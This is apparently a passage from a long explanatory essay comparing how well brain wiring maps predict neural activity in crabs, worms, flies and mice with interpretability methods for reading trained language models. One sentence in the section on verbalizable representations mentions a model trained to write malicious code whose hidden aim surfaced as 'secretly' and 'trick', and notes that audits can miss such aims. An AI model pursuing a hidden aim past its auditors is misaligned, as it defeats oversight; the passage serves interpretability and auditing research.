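Astra's Breakout network differs from the trained networks in too many ways to say exactly why one is so much easier to read. The most useful comparison would be with a trained network of the same size that plays the same game, so that only the origin of the weights differed. Goworek and colleagues decompiled only networks that language models had written. They had trained game-playing networks of similar size, but they asked Astra to describe those, not to turn them into programs.

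To succeed, such a program would have to be much shorter than the weights and still choose nearly the same moves. If models could write one, training would not by itself make a small network unreadable. Failure would count somewhat against Lillicrap and Kording's explanation, at least for this case, because miniature Breakout has only a ball, a paddle and some bricks on a board of 100 squares.

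## Brains whose wiring is mapped

An engineer who has a neural network's weights and architecture can calculate every activation for any input. A neuroscientist who has an animal's connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections, can't do the same, because the map leaves out much of what the weights contain. It may show that one neuron makes twelve synapses onto another, but *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it often doesn't show how strongly or quickly those synapses act, or even whether they excite or inhibit the second neuron. Researchers who want to predict activity from a connectome have to estimate these properties and then compare their predictions with recordings from living animals.

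### Some thirty neurons in a crab

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs* describes the three phases of one of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, in the crab *Cancer borealis*. First, three electrically linked neurons fire together, setting the pace and inhibiting the others. Then a single neuron called LP fires, followed by a group called PY, and the cycle repeats.

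Neuroscientists call a circuit that produces a rhythm like this a central pattern generator. Selverston (1980), in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, doubted that the techniques of the time would ever yield a complete understanding of any but the simplest. The main obstacle was that nobody could identify all the neurons involved. The data were also too limited to test models properly, so researchers made up explanations to fit, and most of these turned out to be wrong. He proposed identifying and characterizing every neuron in a circuit, working out which ones connect, and then analyzing how the synapses behave. In *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits* (2010), he wrote that researchers had described a reasonable number of these circuits well enough to explain how they work.

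In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reported that models of the pyloric circuit can produce much the same rhythm with very different synapse strengths and membrane conductances, which determine how easily various electrical currents pass through each cell's membrane. More recently, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* collected simplified model circuits that all fire in the same order with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

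Many of the parameters that matter also vary two- to sixfold among real crabs, according to Marder (2018) in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*. She suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. Crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but under extreme conditions their rhythms crash, revealing the differences between animals. Averaging measurements from many crabs might therefore produce a set of parameters that doesn't work, even though each crab's own set does.

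The rhythm can also change while the wiring stays the same. Neurons elsewhere in the nervous system supply the ganglion with neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how its cells and synapses behave. When researchers cut off this supply, the rhythm slows and its phases shift relative to one another. The same wiring can therefore produce more than one pattern of activity, much as one games console runs different games, and the wiring diagram alone doesn't show which pattern is under way.

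A connectome shows this circuit's synapses but not the currents inside its cells, and simulations suggest that the currents may matter more. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses a model with three cells and seven synapses, in which each cell has nine currents of its own. The model's rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to those currents.

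A person can understand the pyloric rhythm well enough to explain why its phases follow one another and to describe the circuit in a paragraph. But to predict how a particular crab's rhythm will respond to hot water, they need measurements from that crab.

### Signals without wires in a worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring more thoroughly than that of any other animal. Randi and colleagues tested how well the map predicts the way signals spread. They bred worms whose neurons respond to a beam of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head and watched the others. In 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

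About 6% of the pairs (1,310) passed a strict test for a reliable response. As expected, pairs with a direct synapse were more likely to pass than pairs connected only through other neurons. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so comparing the responses with direct synapses alone isn't quite fair. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, used gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit, and made standard assumptions about the rest. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall agreement was very poor. R², the usual score for such a comparison, is 1 for perfect predictions, and the simulation's was below 0, which means its predictions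 were worse than giving every pair the average response.

Wrong guesses about the strengths of connections could explain this, so Randi and colleagues next used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The score improved but was still poor, so some of the signals evidently weren't traveling along the mapped connections.

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. In the mutants, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but less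 strongly or not at all in the mutants. A search through all the pairs of neurons found 53 that probably communicate only by this route, often about as quickly as neurons with synapses do.

Thompson's evolved chip had the same problem, since some of its cells affected the output although no wire led from them to it. In the worm, at least, researchers know which molecules are responsible and can add them to a map. Randi and colleagues note that signalling by drifting chemicals suits a very small animal and may be slower or weaker in a large brain.

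The measurements also have limits. The modified worms crawl at 0.02 mm per second, against 0.15 for ordinary ones, and the researchers largely immobilized them for the recordings. Many pairs of neurons gave different responses on different occasions, and sometimes a neuron that had been excited was later inhibited. The simulation's assumptions may also be wrong in ways that better connection strengths can't fix. However, none of this explains the RID results, because they don't rely on the simulation.

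Randi and colleagues then used their measured responses to predict which neurons tend to be active together when nobody is stimulating them. These predictions were more accurate than those from either the synapse counts or the simulation. Knowing how each neuron affects the others was more useful than knowing the wiring, but the researchers could learn those effects only by measuring working brains.

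Models of smaller groups of neurons may do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates only a core set of neurons that control crawling. Without stimulation, the model's activity settles into a state that favors moving forward, a bias other researchers have also found in the worm's network.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

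In 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation built from it, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

All the neurons in the simulation follow the same rule. A neuron's voltage drifts toward −52 millivolts when it receives no input. When a neuron that connects to it fires, the voltage moves up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Software had already estimated from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Shiu and colleagues took every other number from earlier research except the effect of a single synapse, which they were free to adjust.

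They mostly studied how a fly decides to eat. When the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fired, so did a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. To check whether this depended on the wiring, they shuffled the connection strengths. The motor neuron fired in every simulation with the real connectome but in only one of 100 shuffled versions.

A larger test used 106 types of neuron that researchers could switch on with light in living flies. The simulation predicted that 11 of these would make a fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four had one. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most of the types had no effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. It is more informative that the simulation found ten of the 14 types that had an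 effect and gave only one false alarm.

Across all their experiments, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found 91% of them correct, or 84% without this screen. Some of the predictions were surprising. Other researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons that responds to low salt makes it attractive to flies. The simulation predicted that these neurons discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from extending its proboscis to very strong sugar, and the flies behaved that way.

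Another prediction shows why it helps to run a connectome as well as look at it. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. Only the first group reliably activated that neuron in the simulation, and recordings from flies confirmed this, although a person reading the map would probably expect both groups to activate it. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three in the simulation, the second group activated the grooming neuron too, but they had not yet tried this in a fly.

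The simulation missed the roles of two neurons involved in feeding. One, called Phantom, makes flies extend the proboscis. It inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so Shiu and colleagues suspect that it works by lifting that neuron's inhibition of others. In the simulation there was no inhibition to lift, because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it. The other neuron, Usnea, had no useful effect in the simulation. When the researchers disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to make signaling peptides, flies behaved as though the neuron had been silenced, which suggests that it relies on the kind of chemical signal Randi and colleagues found in worms.

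The two teams asked different questions, which may explain why the fly's wiring seems far more useful than the worm's. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron affects one movement, in two well-studied circuits that run from the senses toward the muscles. They didn't expect the simulated firing rates to be accurate. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons all over the worm's head. In a similar comparison across the fly's whole brain, the wiring might also predict responses poorly.

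### Fitting the missing numbers

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found a way to estimate some of the numbers a connectome leaves out. They assumed that a circuit in the fly's visual system detects motion, and trained a model of the circuit until it detected motion well.

This part of the fly repeats the same small pattern of cells across the eye. Lappalainen and colleagues mapped the pattern once, from partial reconstructions, and copied it into 721 columns to make a model with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to find. They adjusted these numbers the way engineers train ordinary neural networks, until a second network could work out from the model's activity how things were moving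 in film clips. The second network received only the model's activity at the present moment, so the fly model had to do any comparison over time.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model without using any recordings from flies, then compared the ten that performed best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether 32 types of cell respond to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30. The models also identified the two families of cells that respond to a particular direction of motion.

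The models needed both the full wiring and training on the task. Models with the full wiring but random values for their 734 parameters still predicted responses to brightness well, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Models that were trained but had only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted activity badly.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not ensure that a model's cells responded as the fly's do. One type of cell, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. T4c preferred upward motion in one group of the 50 models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the direction backwards performed almost as well as the correct ones. In the models that preferred downward motion, two of the cells that feed T4c had also swapped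 roles, with the one that should respond to brightening responding to darkening and vice versa. A neuroscientist who measured T4c in a fly could discard these models, and would also learn what the other two cells do.

The method requires researchers to know what the circuit is for. People had studied motion detection in flies for decades before Lappalainen and colleagues chose it as the task. With an unfamiliar part of the brain, researchers wouldn't know which task to train the model on, and the model might learn to perform the wrong task well.

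Researchers can also use the map to guess what a circuit does. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied connections in the same part of the fly and predicted that six types of cell help it to see shapes by responding to lines at particular angles. He left this for others to test. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* predicts, from a model based on the wiring, that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons, even though a short path joins almost any two neurons in the fly's brain. Testing this will require stimulating neurons in living flies. If it is right, neuroscientists could study the brain a piece at a time.

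### How many neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied in general terms how far a few recordings can make up for the neuron and synapse properties missing from a wiring map. In the preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, they describe pairs of simulated networks with identical wiring. One network, the teacher, stands in for the real brain. The other, the student, starts with different values for these properties, and they train it to imitate the teacher's activity.

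Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the wiring often isn't enough to predict neural activity. A student network can have the teacher network's connectome and perform the same task while its neurons behave differently. But if the student also has to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the rest of its neurons tend to match too. A later version of the work, *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025), relates the number of recordings needed to the dimensionality of the activity (roughly how many independent patterns it mixes together), not to the size of the network. If six numbers are enough to describe what a network of 5,000 neurons is doing, a researcher may need to record only a handful of the neurons. Without the connectome, matching a small subset of neurons doesn't make the rest match.

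This is encouraging for people who map brains, but a simulated teacher is an easy case because the student has exactly the right wiring and the right kind of neuron. No model of a worm or a fly has either.

Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on networks that recognize handwritten digits. When each neuron connected to 10% of the neurons it could reach, a model with the right wiring but unknown connection strengths predicted activity well, with a typical correlation of 0.85. The correlation fell to 0.38 when each neuron connected to 80%, because there were many more strengths to find and so more ways to do the task. Giving the model rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases. Real neurons connect to few of their possible partners, so brains may be easier to model in this respect than the densely connected networks engineers often use.

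### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly's brain. Futurism quotes co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross describing "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

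Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It explains that the team combined existing parts. The brain is the simulation by Shiu and colleagues, with the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues attached. The body is another group's simulated fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software sends information about taste and dust to the brain and reads the activity of a few of its output neurons.

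Those neurons signal when to turn, walk or groom, and separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, compute the leg movements. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and the simulation uses only a handful of them. The team chose by hand how strongly each one should affect behaviors such as turning. The team calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. The model also mostly lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. Eon Systems says the results shouldn't yet be taken as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

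The company compares its method with predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the video is weak evidence about the brain because the lifelike walking comes from the controllers. The brain model does contribute the decisions to groom and eat, but Shiu and colleagues had already simulated those without a body.

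Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington published a deliberately absurd counterexample, *The digital sphinx*. They attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination until it moved like a fly. One reviewer described the paper as a way to reduce the company's claim to triviality. Unlike Eon Systems, which left the connections of the fly's brain as they were, Brunton's team trained the whole system to behave convincingly. But if a worm's wiring can steer a fly's body, natural-looking behavior can't show that a simulation has the right wiring. Eon Systems could test this by shuffling the connections in its brain model, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checking how much of the behavior remains.

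*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the brain emulation organization Carboncopies, argues that the field needs to agree on what would count as success. This seems right, because "uploaded" can now mean anything from a running copy of one fly's mind to a wiring diagram that sets off a few reflexes.

### Mouse cortex

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain. The largest resource for the cortex is the MICrONS dataset, which covers part of a mouse's visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* describes it as combining the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 neurons. Some researchers have initialized networks with wiring based on these data and found that they do better on cognitive tasks than ordinary networks. However, a network can improve at a task without becoming a better model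 of the mouse's brain.

A simulation of a patch of cortex shows that activity can reveal little about wiring. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* trained ten models to reproduce recorded activity while keeping connection strengths close to measured values, and ten without that restriction. The two sets matched the recordings about equally well, with scores of 0.73 and 0.70 for firing rates, but they had different wiring rules. In one layer, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion excited each other more strongly in the restricted models, while neurons that prefer lines at the same angle excited each other less in the unrestricted models.

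Models that fit recordings of brain activity can also fail to predict what happens when someone intervenes in the brain. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests networks trained to reproduce the activity of cortical neurons. The kind most researchers use poorly predicted the effects of switching some neurons on or off with light. Adding a few features of real neurons, such as a separation between excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions in simulated data. A doctor deciding how to stimulate a patient's brain needs this kind of prediction more than a good fit to undisturbed activity.

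### The genome as a short program

The genomes of these animals, at least the larger ones, do not list every connection in the nervous system. A genome is written in four letters, so each letter holds two bits of information. Rough arithmetic shows how much of a nervous system it could specify connection by connection.

| | Genome, in letters | Capacity in bits | Bits needed to list the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
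| Worm | 100 million | 200 million | 90,000 |
| Fly's brain | roughly 150 million | 300 million | up to 850 million |
| Human brain | 3 billion | 6 billion | about 4 × 10^15 |

A list of the worm's connections needs a yes or no for every ordered pair of its 302 neurons. The fly's list gives the target of each of its 50 million synapses, using 17 bits per target. Many of those synapses join the same pairs of neurons, so a more efficient list would be shorter and might fit in the genome. For a human, assuming a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, the list is more than half a million times too long for the genome. Genomes also hold the information needed to build the rest of the body, which leaves less room for wiring.

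The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It supports Lillicrap and Kording's claim that the inherited rules are much shorter than a description of the finished brain. Those rules may still be hard to understand, because six billion bits is a lot to read and nobody has fully worked out the chemistry through which genes act.

The size of the genome also doesn't show that people learn most of what their brains contain. A small genome can produce a large structure by repeating a pattern. In the fly's visual system, the pattern of one column, used hundreds of times, accounts for over a million connections. Chance can determine other details that don't matter. We can't infer from the genome's size how much of the human brain's wiring comes from each of repetition, chance and experience.

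Genes could also save space by giving each neuron a rule for adjusting its own currents until its activity is about right, instead of fixing every conductance. Marder mentions models of this kind as a possible explanation of why crabs with such different parameters all produce a working rhythm. The rule would be much shorter than a list of conductances, and it would lead to different conductances in each animal. If the ganglion develops this way, a researcher who knew the rule would understand why all the crabs produce a working rhythm but would still have to measure a particular crab to learn its conductances.

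### How much of the brain learns from scratch?

Steven Byrnes proposes that over 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, an idea set out in Asterisk. He means that this part starts out like a network with random weights and can do little of use until it has learned. In his account, it consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. A smaller part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn rules and supplies the signals that guide what the rest learns.

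An adult can feel ashamed of a mistake in front of a colleague, but no inborn rule can refer to colleagues, because that concept develops only after birth and nobody can predict which neurons will represent it. To explain such feelings, Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the inborn part is about to do. For example, one might start with a tickled baby's inborn laughter, which occurs when there are mild signs of danger but the baby is basically safe. By learning which thoughts come before laughter, the circuit could come to respond to a joke.

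Some findings fit the proposal. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the brain's special-purpose machinery evolved there. The fruit fly's center for learned associations receives signals from about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, so even a fly seems to train different parts of its brain with different feedback. Asterisk itself says that the theory is far from validated in its details. The cell types in particular are indirect evidence, since regions that control breathing, temperature, hunger and sleep may need many kinds of cell for their many different jobs, whether or not the cortex starts out blank.

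Other facts seem to count against the hypothesis. A foal can stand within hours of birth. Regions of the cortex that process sight, touch or faces are in much the same places in most people. In some mammals, neurons in the visual cortex already prefer lines at particular angles when the animal first opens its eyes.

The hypothesis can accommodate each of these. The foal may stand thanks to its brainstem and spinal cord, which Byrnes doesn't count as learning from scratch. Genes could send the nerve fibers from the eyes to the same region in everyone and leave that region to learn from whatever arrives. The retina also produces waves of activity before the eyes open, and the cortex could start learning from those. But a hypothesis compatible with so many inborn abilities is hard to test, and it becomes more plausible only if it rules something out. It should at least rule out cortex that does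 a specific, useful job before it has received any patterned activity.

Connectomes could help settle whether the cortex learns from scratch. If it does, its detailed connections should look close to random early in development and later differ a good deal between adults, while those of the hypothalamus should be similar in every animal from early on. To check this, researchers would need maps of several animals at different ages, and they would have to allow for chance differences. Even among the four worm connectomes that Randi and colleagues consulted, some weak synapses appear in only one.

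If Byrnes is right, the fly results may be a poor guide to how useful a human connectome would be. Flies feed, groom and detect motion without being taught, and the models that predict these abilities needed no information about a particular fly's experiences. A harder test would be to train one fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and an untrained fly's, and ask someone who has only the two maps which fly was trained and what it learned to avoid.

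## Reading the weights and the activations of trained networks

Researchers who study a trained network have most of the information that people who map brains lack, but they still have to find out what the network's weights and activations stand for. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes his colleague Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic program to "open the black box and understand all its pieces".

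### Weights as a compiled program

Software called a compiler usually translates a finished program into machine instructions, known as a binary, and discards the names of the variables. Someone who has only the binary must work out what each part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this with reading a neural network. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. A variable corresponds to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a fixed mixture of neurons.

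Engineers can understand an operating system without testing it on every possible input, because its code is a finite description of what it does on all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every possible picture, so being unable to test every picture doesn't rule out understanding the network. Olah warns that reading the weights should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, so nobody should expect a short explanation.

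It also suggests starting with the activations. The line "y = x + 5" is meaningless to somebody who doesn't know what x and y are. A weight likewise describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on what the two activations represent. Olah therefore thinks the central task is to split the activations into variables that people can understand separately. He thinks this matters more than finding modules, because a program with no coherent variables in its memory would be much more unpleasant to read than one written as a single giant function.

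Programs usually keep each thing in one place in memory, partly because processors handle memory in bytes. Networks also tend to do this, but less strongly. Their activation function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero, acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the network to represent a concept with a single neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which Olah calls a really tricky problem.

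Someone who takes a binary apart knows that it came from source code with variables. A network has no such source code, so researchers can't assume that its activations divide cleanly into variables. They call the variables they hope to find features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes this notion as central yet elusive. Olah has trouble defining it too, because requiring a feature to be a property that people can name excludes any that people don't understand, but if a feature can be any function of the input, a detector for "car or cat" is as good a feature as a detector for cars.

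### More concepts than neurons

Researchers suspect that neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own direction:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that concept's row and adds the results. When only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The test for A gives 1, and the tests for B and C give −0.5, which the network can turn into zero. Each concept is therefore easy to detect when it occurs alone, although someone watching only the first neuron would see it respond to all three. When A and B occur together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and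 the tests for A and B each give only 0.5, so superposition works well only if the concepts seldom occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. Researchers record many activations of the network they want to study. For each recorded list of activations x, the autoencoder calculates a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

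‖x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second penalizes it for using many features at once, and the researchers choose λ to balance the two. They also fix the length of the directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Afterwards, people or language models look at the texts on which each feature is strongest and label the feature accordingly, for example "Texas".

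A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state but not how the network reached it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a related tool called a transcoder. It takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output, so researchers can substitute it for those neurons and trace how features affect other features. In the paper's version, a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer, which shortens the chains of steps a person has to follow.

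### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released the previous October. Their transcoder had 30 million features, of which only about 235 were active at a typical word. For each prompt, they built a diagram called an attribution graph, in which arrows show how strongly each active feature pushed later features and the output:

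1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and attention patterns.
2. They run the transcoder in place of the neurons, keep the recorded attention patterns, and add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong. The outputs now match exactly.
3. They calculate each arrow by multiplying the strength of the earlier feature by the weight that connects it to the later one.
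4. They remove features and arrows that barely affect the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features while losing about 20% of the explained behavior.
5. They group features with similar meanings by hand.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for the word "capital" together led to the answer, Austin. A weaker route went directly from Dallas to Austin.

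The graph describes the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" made it output something that wasn't a capital. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made it output "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced "Sacramento".

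Another graph traced how the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Nobody could have learned this from the output alone. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

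They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues ran more formal tests. In one, on a smaller model, they left out words that the model got wrong or could predict very easily. On the remaining prompts, the transcoder alone chose the same next word as the original 50% of the time. When they changed activations in both the original and the corrected transcoder, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

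The method also takes the attention patterns as given. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". A simple network can supply "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. An attribution graph would show that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not why the network attended to it.

### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph is an annotated trace, or at least part of one. The Dallas graph is like the table of the factorial program's run from 3, which doesn't by itself show what the program does with 7. To predict what a model will do with new prompts, researchers need something closer to the program's text.

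Ameisen and colleagues looked for this in the weights that connect their features, which are the same for every prompt. These weights were harder to read than the graphs. Features in superposition share neurons, so two features can have a sizable weight between them even if they are unrelated. On a single prompt, most features have a strength of zero, so their weights contribute nothing. But a list that covers all prompts includes all of these accidental weights.

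They did succeed with the addition of small numbers. The model combines several partial methods rather than carrying digits as people learn to do at school. One method finds the last digit, while another estimates the size of the answer. For 28 + 45, the first would give a final 3 and the second an estimate in the seventies, which together make 73.

Labels can also mislead a researcher who moves from one prompt to the next. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds mostly to texts about the state's law and government. Its connection with law is irrelevant to finding the capital but may matter a lot for other prompts. So a researcher who has labeled every feature would still have to find out what each one contributes on different prompts.

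Lindsey and colleagues compare their task with biology, where evolution's simple principles produce intricate mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was that the model's workings were complex, even on easy prompts. One would expect this from Lillicrap and Kording's argument, though a tool that accounts for only part of a network may also make the network look more complex than it is.

### The words a model is ready to use

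A description that covers many prompts may have to leave out most of the detail. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) focus on one question about the activations, namely which words they make the model more likely to say, now or later.

To answer it, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations h at layer ℓ would change the activations at the final layer, where the model chooses its words. They average the result over many positions in a thousand prompts:

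J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J_ℓ is a table of numbers for that layer. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ, and then by the table the model uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because J_ℓ is an average, the scores reflect what the activations would usually lead to, and the same J_ℓ can be used for every prompt.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" scored highly. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In successive layers, the top words included "nine" and then "seven", although neither appeared in the output.

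Usually no more than about 25 words are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. This small part largely determines what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations that represent a concept into the part made up of these word directions and the rest. Swapping one concept for another in the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made the swap in the rest, which contained about 93% of the variation. When they suppressed the word directions, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning.

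The researchers compare this with the global workspace theory of the brain, in which many specialized processes run separately and a few results become available to all of them. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they acknowledge that information passes through a language model's layers in one direction instead of circulating as it does in a brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that some of the findings came after they sent the researchers questions about an early draft.

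So useful summaries of a trained language model exist, at least for the part of its activity that it can put into words. Like the rule for solid blocks in Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automaton, they correctly predict some things while ignoring most of the system's state.

The method can miss information that the model uses. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but "past" was not among the method's top words. The word appeared when they asked when the events took place, though the model had evidently used the information in both cases. The method can expose a hidden aim, since it turned up "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. But an auditor who found no such words could not conclude that the model had no hidden aim. The method also misses ideas that the model has no single word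 for, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

### Taking the weights apart

Knowing that "nine" was active before "seven" doesn't explain how the network subtracted 2. Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes this point about all methods that read activations. Its researchers have tried to divide up the weights instead.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list and looks for several lists of the same length that add up to it. Each of these lists, called components, should correspond to one mechanism. The method looks for the components that give the shortest description of what the network does with each input, so its objective is compactness, which Lillicrap and Kording thought trained networks lacked. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun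 and Sharkey (2025) judged the method impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement uses smaller pieces and tests them by weakening them at random.

In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a successor that they could apply to a whole small language model. The weights between two layers form a table W, and the method writes each table as a sum:

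W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece adds one pattern, u, to the output in proportion to how strongly the incoming activations match another pattern, v. If v is (1, 1), u is (3, 0) and the incoming activations are 2 and 5, the match is 2 + 5 = 7, so the piece adds 7 × 3 = 21 to the first output and nothing to the second. Δ is whatever the pieces don't account for.

A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each word of the input, as a number g between 0 and 1. To test the estimates, the software multiplies every piece by a mask that may be anything from g to 1. A piece with g = 1 has to stay as it is, while a piece with g = 0 may be weakened or removed. If the estimates are right, no permitted choice of masks should change the output much. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

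a · D(random masks) + b · D(worst masks) + c · Σgᵖ + d · F + e · ‖Δ‖²

D measures how far the masked network's predictions move from the original's. In the first term the software chooses masks at random, and in the second it searches for the masks that change the predictions most. The third term keeps the number of important pieces small, and the researchers choose the positive number p. F penalizes pieces that are important for many inputs, which encourages the method to separate mechanisms it might otherwise merge. The last term keeps the remainder small, and a to e set the balance between the terms.

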